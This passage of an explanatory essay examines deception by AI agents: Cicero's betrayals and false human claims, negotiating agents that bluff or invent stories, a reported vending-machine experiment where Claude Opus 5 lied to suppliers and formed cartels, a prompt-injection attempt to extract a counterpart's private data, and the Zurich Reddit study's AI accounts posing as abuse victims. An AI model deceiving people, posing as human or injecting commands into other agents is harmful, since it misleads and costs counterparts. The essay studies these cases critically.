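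The broken deals are weaker evidence of deception. Park and colleagues require an honest commitment to be sincere when made and kept afterwards, but people break promises they meant to keep, and Diplomacy players expect it. Cicero's explanation to Russia is also doubtful evidence, because Cicero's intents contained orders but no reasons, so the language model probably produced the kind of thing players say after a betrayal.

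The girlfriend excuse could never have been true. It was also the least deliberate of the three, because the planner, which handled only orders, had no part in it. The team knew that the language model tended to invent details of a personal life, since players chat about theirs in the records. To reduce this, they blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but the list couldn't cover everything. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have led the other player to trust Cicero more by making it seem human.

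### When people knew a bot was playing

Selected transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in 24 new games (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). People filled 69 of the 168 seats, and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The researchers told the players beforehand that they would face a computer, but not which powers it controlled.

Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 59 per cent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. Its advantage varied widely between powers. As Austria it averaged 7.9 supply centres at the end, against 1.0 for people, but as Italy Cicero and people were nearly level.

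To detect broken commitments, the researchers' software compared the moves players promised in messages with their final orders. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the players began talking. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that had not been in the plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
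|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure Cicero broke its word less often than people did. However, only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The software also couldn't recognise the betrayal of a general alliance, or of a promise built up over a long conversation. These results suggest that Cicero was fairly reliable about specific moves, but they don't rule out the larger deceptions Park and colleagues describe.

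People still trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of its messages, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They also lied to it more often, marking roughly 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with roughly 2 per cent of their messages to each other (45 messages).

This distrust makes the persuasion result harder to interpret. Players became good at spotting Cicero as a game went on, and may have ignored suggestions they would have taken from a person. Its messages may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where hardly anyone suspected a bot.

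Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games between copies of Cicero, letting some copies talk and silencing the others. The most helpful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero seems to have won mainly by predicting moves and planning around them, and much less by persuading other players.

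### Making betrayal costly, or easier to spot

The Cicero team's Reddit answer also claimed that the best players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust. This depends on the victims retaliating. *Negotiation and Honesty in Artificial Intelligence Methods for the Board Game of Diplomacy* (Kramár et al., 2022) studied programs that could agree on contracts about their next moves. These programs did better than ones that couldn't negotiate, but they were vulnerable to others that signed contracts and broke them when that helped them. The researchers then had the victims retaliate, either by refusing further deals or by working against the offender for the rest of the game. Working against the offender greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, which made mostly truthful negotiation worthwhile.

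No people took part in those experiments. This kind of punishment also works only while the victim can still reach the offender. The 2022 league hid usernames during play, so a victim could retaliate within a game but could not easily recognise Cicero in the next one.

Another defence is to help people see a betrayal coming, since typical players struggle to recognise an offer that is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) applies Cicero's value function, which estimates how good a move or position is, to the proposals people receive, to help warn them of a possible betrayal. Cicero used these estimates to decide when dropping an ally would benefit it.

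### Lies about moves and lies about being human

Players in the 2022 league did not know that Cicero was in their games, because Meta had not told them. The website carried only a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. After the league, the team told all the players about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and offered a way to contact the researchers.

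People who play Diplomacy accept that others may lie about orders, alliances and third parties' plans. They can discount what they hear and retaliate in the game. A player Cicero betrays has been deceived, because they end up with a false belief, but they have no grounds for complaint. A commenter on the blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* went further, comparing Cicero's betrayals to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that attacks despite a peace treaty, and thought it made little sense to call this deception.

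The comparison doesn't extend to Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend. People who play Civilization against the computer know that it is a computer. Diplomacy's rules give players reason to doubt each other's promises, but not to doubt that the other players are people, and the league players had no particular reason to wonder. The subject of a lie matters less than what the players have agreed to treat as part of the game. Someone who covers up a betrayal by claiming to have mistyped an order is still playing within those terms. A human player who invents a phone call to excuse a silence tells a small social lie that most opponents would forgive, but a program that gives the same excuse also claims to be a person.

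Meta withheld the fact that one player was an AI partly because the other players would have used it, which is evidence that it mattered to them. The notice on the website was a poor substitute for telling them, because a reader could easily have concluded that games outside the AI modes had only human players. The players' later consent to publication could not cover the games they had already played. The harm was small, at most some leisure time and a few league places, and the team disclosed everything in the end. But the researchers are more responsible for this deception than the program is, because they chose to let people believe that all their opponents were human.

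Meta had a less deceptive option. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that a bot was present without saying which player it was, and could still measure how well it played. Meta could have asked league members in advance whether they would accept a bot in some unspecified games over the season, then tested whether Cicero could pass as human when nobody was looking for a bot in a given game. Those who agreed would have known they might be playing a bot, just as volunteers in a drug trial know they might be taking a placebo.

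## Agents that bargain over prices

Unlike Diplomacy players, who start each new game level with everyone else, people who haggle badly over a car or a salary have to live with the result, and many of them never chose to bargain. Software already takes part in such deals. In 2022 Walmart began using a program made by Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recount in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025).

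When a bargaining agent misjudges what its principal wants or will pay, the principal loses money. The more accurately the agent estimates the worst price the counterpart would accept, the more the counterpart may lose.

### What the other side's limit is worth

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest price a buyer will pay. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, the prices between them form the bargaining zone. Any deal in that zone leaves both parties better off than no deal.

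Suppose Nadia is selling a piano and won't take less than $600, while Omar would pay up to $900. If they agree on a price, they divide a gain of $300. At $750, each gains $150, and at $880, Nadia gains $280 and Omar gains $20. Each would like to know the other's limit and keep their own secret.

Now suppose Nadia knows only that Omar's limit lies between $600 and $1,000, with every figure equally likely, and that she can name one final price. At a price *p* he buys with probability (1,000 − *p*)/400, and she gains *p* − 600. Her average gain is

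(*p* − 600) × (1,000 − *p*) / 400

which is highest when *p* is 800. She then sells half the time and gains $100 on average. An agent that studies Omar's messages might do better. It might work out whether his limit is above or below $800, or it might work out the exact figure.

| What Nadia's agent knows | Price it names | Chance of a sale | Nadia's average gain | Omar's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
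| Only the range | $800 | 50% | $100 | $50 |
| Which half of the range | $800 or $700 | 75% | $125 | $62.50 |
| The exact limit | Omar's limit | 100% | $200 | $0 |

The rough estimate helps both of them. If Omar's limit is in the upper half, he pays the $800 he would have paid anyway. If it is in the lower half, the price drops to $700, and he may get a piano he would otherwise have gone without. With the exact figure, every worthwhile sale goes through, but Nadia takes the whole gain. That is an extreme case, because a real buyer can make counter-offers, shop elsewhere or refuse a price that leaves him nothing. He may also have his own agent working out Nadia's $600.

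An agent can narrow down another player's limit by elimination. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built agents that do this in a trading game for three players. Everyone starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. The agents begin by treating all values in that range as equally likely. If a player refuses to give up four blue chips for four green ones, an agent concludes that the player values a blue chip at 50 cents or more, and discards the lower values. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

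Groups of these agents made 74 to 80 per cent of the largest total gain the chips allowed. In the version with three colours, groups of people made 59 per cent, and the better language-model agents, which ran on a 2024 model, made 62 per cent. The inferring agents' groups gained more even though their offers were greedy and often refused. People played only with people, so we can't tell from the experiment how much such an agent would take from a person. The results do suggest that inferring limits helps agents find worthwhile trades as well as divide a fixed sum.

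### Agents that learned to feign interest

In an early experiment, bargaining agents trained on human conversation learned a form of bluffing that the researchers had not asked for. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech had pairs of people negotiate over text chat to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth different numbers of points to each person, neither could see the other's values, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

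The researchers trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 of these conversations. They then let it practise against a fixed copy of the imitator and rewarded it for the points it won. Some versions also drafted several replies, simulated the rest of the conversation after each, and sent the one with the best average score.

Some of the resulting agents asked for items they didn't value so that they could concede them later. Suppose an agent values the ball at 8 points, each of two books at 1, and the hat at 0. It asks for the ball and the hat. When the other side objects, it gives up the hat and keeps the ball. The agent loses no points, but the other side thinks it has won something and may feel that it owes a concession in return.

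Lewis and colleagues described this as deceit that the agents learned without any human design. The agents may not have represented anyone's beliefs, because a habit of asking for worthless items first would have earned the same points. The tactics could also backfire, since people who faced the agents trained to score points often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a program that kept holding out.

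Those networks were tiny by present standards, but stronger systems can behave much worse when their goal is to make money. Miranda (2026) reports in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 formed cartels, lied to suppliers and betrayed other AI agents to earn more in a vending-machine experiment in July 2026.

### Whether business is like poker

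Albert Carr defended this sort of conduct among people in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, a 1968 article in the Harvard Business Review. He thought that business, like poker, has its own ethics, which permit bluffing. He argued that saying something false is not wrong when everyone concerned knows that nobody expects the truth, and that people in business know this about each other. A company may not break the law, just as a poker player may not keep an ace up his sleeve, but Carr thought that within the law it may plan its strategy with only profit in mind.

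The argument depends on the word "everyone". *Business and Game-Playing* (1997), by the philosopher Daryl Koehn, lists ways in which the comparison with poker fails. Poker players stake their own money, but a business deal can affect people who took no part in it, such as employees, customers and a factory's neighbours. Someone who needs a job or a flat can't opt out of bargaining, and may not know that the other side is treating it as a game.

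Other philosophers kept part of Carr's conclusion. Thomas Carson argued in *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) that a negotiator may usually misstate a reservation price, as a kind of self-defence, if there is good reason to think the other party is doing the same. The permission then depends on the other party rather than on the customs of a trade. If Omar tells Nadia frankly that he can pay $900 and needs the piano by Friday, she has nothing to defend herself against. Fritz Allhoff, in *Business Bluffing Reconsidered* (2003), instead defended bluffs about reservation prices on the ground that both negotiators endorse the practice.

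Carr's case is convincing for two professional buyers who haggle every week, but weak for a shopper who types a question into a store's chat window and doesn't realise that the answer is an opening bid. An agent could meet both kinds of people, and it has less excuse than a human trader for treating them alike, because if it can model someone well enough to estimate their limit, it can probably also tell whether they know they are haggling.

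### The rule American lawyers work under

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, fall between the positions of Carr and his critics. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. According to an official comment, negotiators do not ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's claims about what settlement it would accept, as statements of material fact.

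A price limit matters to the other side, but the comment excuses false statements about it because negotiators expect and discount them. This in effect accepts Carr's premise, but only for the topic where it is most plausible. Under the association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), by contrast, an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20.

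The rule binds lawyers and not software, but it offers a useful test for four things an agent might do in the piano sale.

Nadia's agent might infer that Omar would go to $900. Rule 4.1 covers what lawyers tell people, so it does not restrict inference, and a lawyer who never tried to estimate the other side's limit would serve the client badly. The objections concern where the evidence came from and how the agent uses it. Omar chose to send his quick replies and his question about delivery, but he did not choose to share a bank balance that Nadia bought from a data broker. If his limit is high because his daughter has an exam on Saturday, the agent would be manipulating him by holding back its final offer until late on Friday, when he is too anxious to think clearly, even if everything it told him was true.

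Concealing one's own limit is the least controversial of the four. Lawyers have no general duty to tell the other side relevant facts, and bargaining would hardly work if they did, since a party who reveals an exact limit may lose the whole gain from the deal. This freedom to withhold facts covers what Omar will pay, but not everything about the piano. If he asks about its condition and Nadia's agent tries to hide a cracked soundboard by replying, truthfully, that she has had the piano tuned every year, the reply is a misleading half-truth. The comment on Rule 4.1 treats such half-truths as possible misrepresentations.

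Suppose Omar's agent bluffs that he can't go above $700. The rule allows this, and on Carson's view it is acceptable if Nadia is bluffing too. But the convention of bluffing may not fully apply to software. People are used to computers reporting balances and credit limits accurately, so they may believe a program's stated maximum when they wouldn't believe a car dealer's. If the agent said its settings prevented it from offering more than $700, that would be a false claim about something its owner could check, which is hard to excuse as posturing.

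Nadia's agent fails the test if it invents a rival who has offered $850. American courts have treated such a lie as more than sales talk. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for allegedly inventing another person's offer of a higher rent.

James J. White, a law professor, wrote in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) that a negotiator has to be truthful and mislead the opponent at the same time. The last two lies both aim to shift the price through a false belief, but Omar can protect himself from the first much more easily than from the second. He knows that sellers overstate their minimum, so he can discount what Nadia claims about hers. He can't discount a rival bid in the same way, because some rival bids are real and honest sellers mention them. An invented bid also harms those honest sellers, since buyers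 stop believing them.

### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

Most research on bargaining agents uses imaginary goods. The company Anthropic used real ones in an experiment with its own Claude models at its San Francisco office in December 2025, and published the results as *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each of the 69 participating employees for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting the employees they represented.

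Four versions of the market ran at the same time, and people exchanged goods based on only one of them. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model.

People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is considerable given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a person's broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike for the same person to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic's researchers note that the price estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was better at finding good opportunities.

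The participants did not seem to notice the price gap. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 while Haiku's averaged 4.06. An average near the middle is only weak evidence that the deals seemed fair, because complaints in opposite directions cancel out. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. In so small a group, chance could easily produce that split, but so could a real preference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the price gap exists than that people don't notice it.

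The volunteers had agreed to let agents trade for them, but Anthropic did not tell them it was comparing models until they had completed the survey. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because goods changed hands only in the version where every agent was Opus. A company that gave paying customers agents of different strength without telling them would not have that defence.

The owners' instructions mattered much less than which AI model their agent ran on. Some people wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, and one asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

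Some agents also made things up. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one apologised for a delay and blamed it on moving into a new home. Like Cicero's mention of a girlfriend, this was probably an imitation of how people write online. Another participant had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it was poor and had holes in its boots, and it got a bike for $65 when the seller had asked for $75. Colleagues could enjoy this as a joke, but a stranger who believed it would be giving a discount out of pity for a fictional person.

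### How little the agents knew, and how little ruthlessness gained

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), published in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent had understood their tastes. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, gives the number of participants as 201.

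The typical agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would get 50 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and much less because they traded badly. With such a poor model of its owner's preferences, even an agent that negotiates well may get an excellent price for a book its owner doesn't much want.

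The researchers reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander reports that half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half had orders to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much. Deliberate generosity may explain part of the small gap between the ruthless and cooperative agents. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) reports that some cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

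This weakens the argument that an agent has to be ruthless to serve its principal well, since principals in this market lost very little when their agents were considerate of others. But book swaps are an easy test, because tastes differ and both people can leave with something they prefer. When the parties are bargaining only over price, the principal loses every dollar that its agent concedes out of consideration for the other side.

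### What a large competition found about warmth

Vaccaro and colleagues tested bargaining styles on a much larger scale. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, and each agent negotiated with every other. One task was the sale of a chair, where only the price was negotiable. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so each side could concede on issues it cared about less and gain on those it cared about more.

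The researchers' paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, while Colliander and 凤凰网 both give more than 180,000. The lower figure fits the design, since about 200 agents each meeting every other agent in both roles in three tasks would produce 119,400 negotiations. Neither article explains the higher figure, but both describe what appears to be the same study, with negotiations over jobs and leases, so it most likely comes from a later count that includes more rounds. The results below come from the paper's 120,000 negotiations.

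A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and an effort to understand the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached agreement more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. In tasks with several issues, warm agents also won more points for themselves. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant agents got more.

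These findings are compatible. If a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations at 50 points each and a cold one closes 70 per cent at 60, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42, even though the cold one earns more per deal. Colliander repeats a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management that warm agents performed better throughout, which leaves out this trade-off. If the counterpart can't walk away, an agent would gain little from warmth and something from dominance, and these counterparts most need protection. The study is also correlational, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

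Instructions seem to have mattered more here than in Anthropic's experiments. One reason is that every agent in the competition ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions. The entrants also had days to test and refine their instructions. Qian and colleagues note that in a marketplace study by Imas, Lee and Misra, where people also wrote their agents' instructions, results varied more than in bargaining between people. So even if everyone had the same model, those who were good at instructing it might still get better deals.

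Some agents attacked the other agent instead of bargaining with it. In prompt injection, one party hides commands in its messages that the other side's language model may obey as if they came from its own principal. One agent in the competition used prompt injection to try to get private information from its counterpart. Vaccaro and colleagues count it among the effective tactics that existing negotiation theory does not fully explain. Rule 4.1 concerns false statements, and an injected command might not state anything. Injecting a command is more like reading the other lawyer's notes than bluffing, and nobody consents to it by agreeing to haggle. If an injected command makes an agent reveal its owner's limit, the owner loses money even though nobody has changed their mind about the price.

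### What happens when people face an agent

All the price and performance gaps above come from agents bargaining with other agents. There is much less evidence on what happens to a person who bargains with an agent.

In the human part of the competition, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents by March 2024. The researchers were still collecting data because they needed about 100 negotiations per agent to rank the agents reliably. They found that people's ratings of how a negotiation had felt correlated moderately with the ratings AI counterparts gave (r = 0.54). This suggests that people also respond well to warm agents, but it does not show how much money an agent can get out of them.

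In other studies, people outwitted the software. Schneider and colleagues, in *Negotiating with LLMs* (2023), had more than 40 people haggle with a language model over a price. The prices they achieved varied widely, and some people tricked the model into deals that went against its instructions. The paper describes a gap in skill between people who knew how to handle such a system and people who did not. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the gap, and perhaps who benefits from it, may have changed.

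*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in the Harvard Business Review, reports that Walmart's pilot of a negotiating program reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers approached and saved the company about 1.5 per cent on average. These suppliers were businesses, and they knew they were dealing with a program. A tenant renewing a lease is in a weaker position, and nobody has measured how one fares against a current model that has analysed data on thousands of tenants.

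### What an agent owes the other side

Lawyers have a stricter rule for dealing with people who have no lawyer. Under Model Rule 4.3, they may not state or imply that they are disinterested, and they must make reasonable efforts to correct any misunderstanding about whose side they are on. This would be a sensible minimum for agents that bargain with the public. A store's AI assistant that greets customers by name, asks about their plans and says it has found them a price can easily seem to be working for them. Its owner should have to make clear that it works for the store, especially if its manner is warm, since warmth makes the mistake more likely.

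Another problem arises when one company supplies the agents for both sides. In Project Deal, each agent worked for one person, but the same company ran all of them, and Claude learned the price limits of both buyers and sellers by interviewing them. A law firm generally can't represent both the buyer and the seller in a contested sale unless both give informed consent. Nobody has set an equivalent rule for AI companies. The provider would at least need to prevent each agent from seeing the other side's limits, and could not favour whichever customer paid it more without telling the other.

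It is harder to say whether beating a weaker agent is unfair. Few people would call it cheating to hire the best lawyer one can afford. But someone who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it, whereas people represented by Haiku did not know which model they had and may not have been able to tell from the results. Telling users how their agent compares with those it is likely to meet would remove some of this unfairness, but it would not help those who can't afford a better one. According to the 凤凰网 account, Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, thinks capable models could bargain expertly for people who never had the time to learn how or the money to hire someone, or could add to the advantage of those who already have the most.

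In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had turned to law firms for help with these questions. According to Colliander's summary, two people familiar with the matter told the paper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome for the other side. It was considering situations ranging from haggling over goods and customer service disputes to negotiating a better salary offer. Anthropic declined to comment, and neither Colliander nor 凤凰网 describes any advice the firms gave.

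The company was reportedly also working out norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check back with its user and how to make it wary of other agents without making it paranoid. Frequent checks would have prevented an agent in Project Deal from buying its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. But they also take up the user's time, which the agent is supposed to save.

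Another idea was to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The document would show what the user had authorised, and the counterpart could cite it if the agent broke the rules. For that to work, the counterpart would need to see the rules, though not the price limit. Some of the rules would also have to protect the counterpart, and a user who wants the best possible price has little reason to add such rules. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers also point out in the Project Swap report that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. These proposals mainly protect the client, and an agent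 could meet all of these requirements while telling the counterpart about rival bidders who don't exist.

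## The Reddit experiment on people who had not agreed to it

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who, unlike the employees in Anthropic's trading experiments, had not volunteered for a study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, and let other members assume that people were writing. Most members learned of the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the forum's volunteer moderators announced it.

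### How the forum records a changed mind

On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Direct replies must challenge at least part of the view. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". In one discussion, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. Another user asked why schools shouldn't raise pay for all teachers, and the poster called this a good argument and awarded a delta.

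Deltas are convenient for researchers because people whose minds have changed award them publicly and unprompted. But a delta can mark a small concession, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

### What the accounts did

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

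| Condition | What the reply was based on | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

To build the profiles, a separate model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which suggested clues such as regional slang, references to college life and hints of a time zone. The prompt also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".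 The researchers probably included this claim to stop the model from refusing the task.

Many of the comments included an invented life story. In their announcement, *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. One comment, written as a man's memory of statutory rape, described how a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15.

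Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The model found a first-person claim to some identity in 43 per cent of them. The label covers minor claims, such as being a centrist, as well as serious ones. The released comments aren't marked by experimental condition, so nobody can tell whether the accounts with profiles invented more identities.

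### What the results are worth

The AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. The researchers calculated that the personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of the forum's regular commenters. After the outcry they decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. Outsiders have only the draft's summary figures and can't recalculate them.

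The biggest weakness is missing data. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. If unimpressed posters deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. But even if none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, the overall rate would fall from about 15 per cent to 7, assuming the three conditions were about equal in size. That is still more than double the human baseline, so deletions alone probably don't explain the gap. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for bots and trolls among the forum's users, so some of the users it counted as persuaded may have been bots.

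The accounts' success is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have come from good arguments and some from false testimony, which an honest human commenter can't offer. AI has since beaten human persuaders in trials with consenting participants, so the general finding is plausible, but this experiment adds little to the evidence for it.

The researchers profiled people without permission, and the profiles made no measurable difference to how persuasive the replies were. Personalised replies earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, a difference of about two deltas if each condition had a third of the posts. With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 7 points worse to 10 points better.

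### Who objected, and why

The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected that the accounts had targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

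Some critics worried more about the forum than about individual posters. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research added that the accounts had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated. The Coalition also feared that companies would use the scandal as an excuse to shut out other researchers, as they had after earlier scandals.

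### The defence and the conditions for deception

The researchers told the moderators that they had tested persuasion in "an ethical scenario", since people come to the forum to ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the rule on AI content, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. This defence has some force, because people who run covert influence campaigns don't label their comments, and a trial with labelled comments would not measure what such a campaign could achieve.

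Research ethics allows some deception. Psychologists sometimes give volunteers a cover story because knowing the study's true purpose would change how they behave. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), sets out when researchers may do without consent altogether. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the lack of consent. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. When they study a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it. Ethics committees exist to check such conditions in advance.

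Most of the comments probably met the standard for risk, because people go to r/ChangeMyView for blunt disagreement. The stories of abuse are harder to defend. Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. The researchers' manual checks are also less reassuring than they sound, since someone on the team must have read and approved the statutory rape story. Another account, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal, but its own rules list deliberate deception and experiments on unwitting subjects among the designs that can harm participants.

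The claim that there was no alternative is only partly true. Researchers can ask people to join a persuasion study without telling them whether they will be talking to a person or a machine, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did. Volunteers in such a study know they are being observed, so it is less realistic. The Zurich team could have kept more of the realism by asking members to agree in advance to some unlabelled AI replies, as Meta could have done with its Diplomacy league. The moderators would have had to allow it, and they say they would have declined. Their refusal would have meant that the people concerned didn't want to take part, which doesn't make the question scientifically unanswerable.

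Even if the experiment needed secrecy, that need justified hiding only that an AI wrote the comments. The accounts could have argued about teachers' pay without claiming to be anyone in particular, and two of the three conditions worked without profiles.

Ethics review failed in several ways. In April 2024 the researchers submitted the project to a university ethics committee as one of four studies of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice wasn't binding, and they didn't follow it. The moderators also report that during the experiment the team switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones, without consulting it again. According to Swissinfo's *How a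 fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. But it had already given the principal investigator a formal warning.

The researchers voluntarily disclosed the study to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The posters heard nothing for nearly six more weeks, while the moderators waited for the university to answer their complaint. The moderators' announcement gave contact addresses but no way for people to withdraw their data. The researchers later decided to stop using the data, so nobody needed to withdraw theirs.

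### Using old posts instead of live people

The moderators contrasted the experiment with one by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were. With an archive, researchers can have a model answer old posts and ask recruited readers to compare its replies with the human ones, so nobody on the forum meets a bot or hears a false story. This method can measure which reply readers find more convincing, but not whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

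It doesn't fully solve the problem of consent either. People who wrote on the forum to help strangers think probably didn't expect a company to use their words to measure how well its software persuades. OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on the site's content, but the writers themselves didn't give that permission. Still, reusing what people have published is a much smaller imposition than intervening in their lives. The moderators made the same distinction when they told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, but could not accept "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

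### What people in a debate agree to

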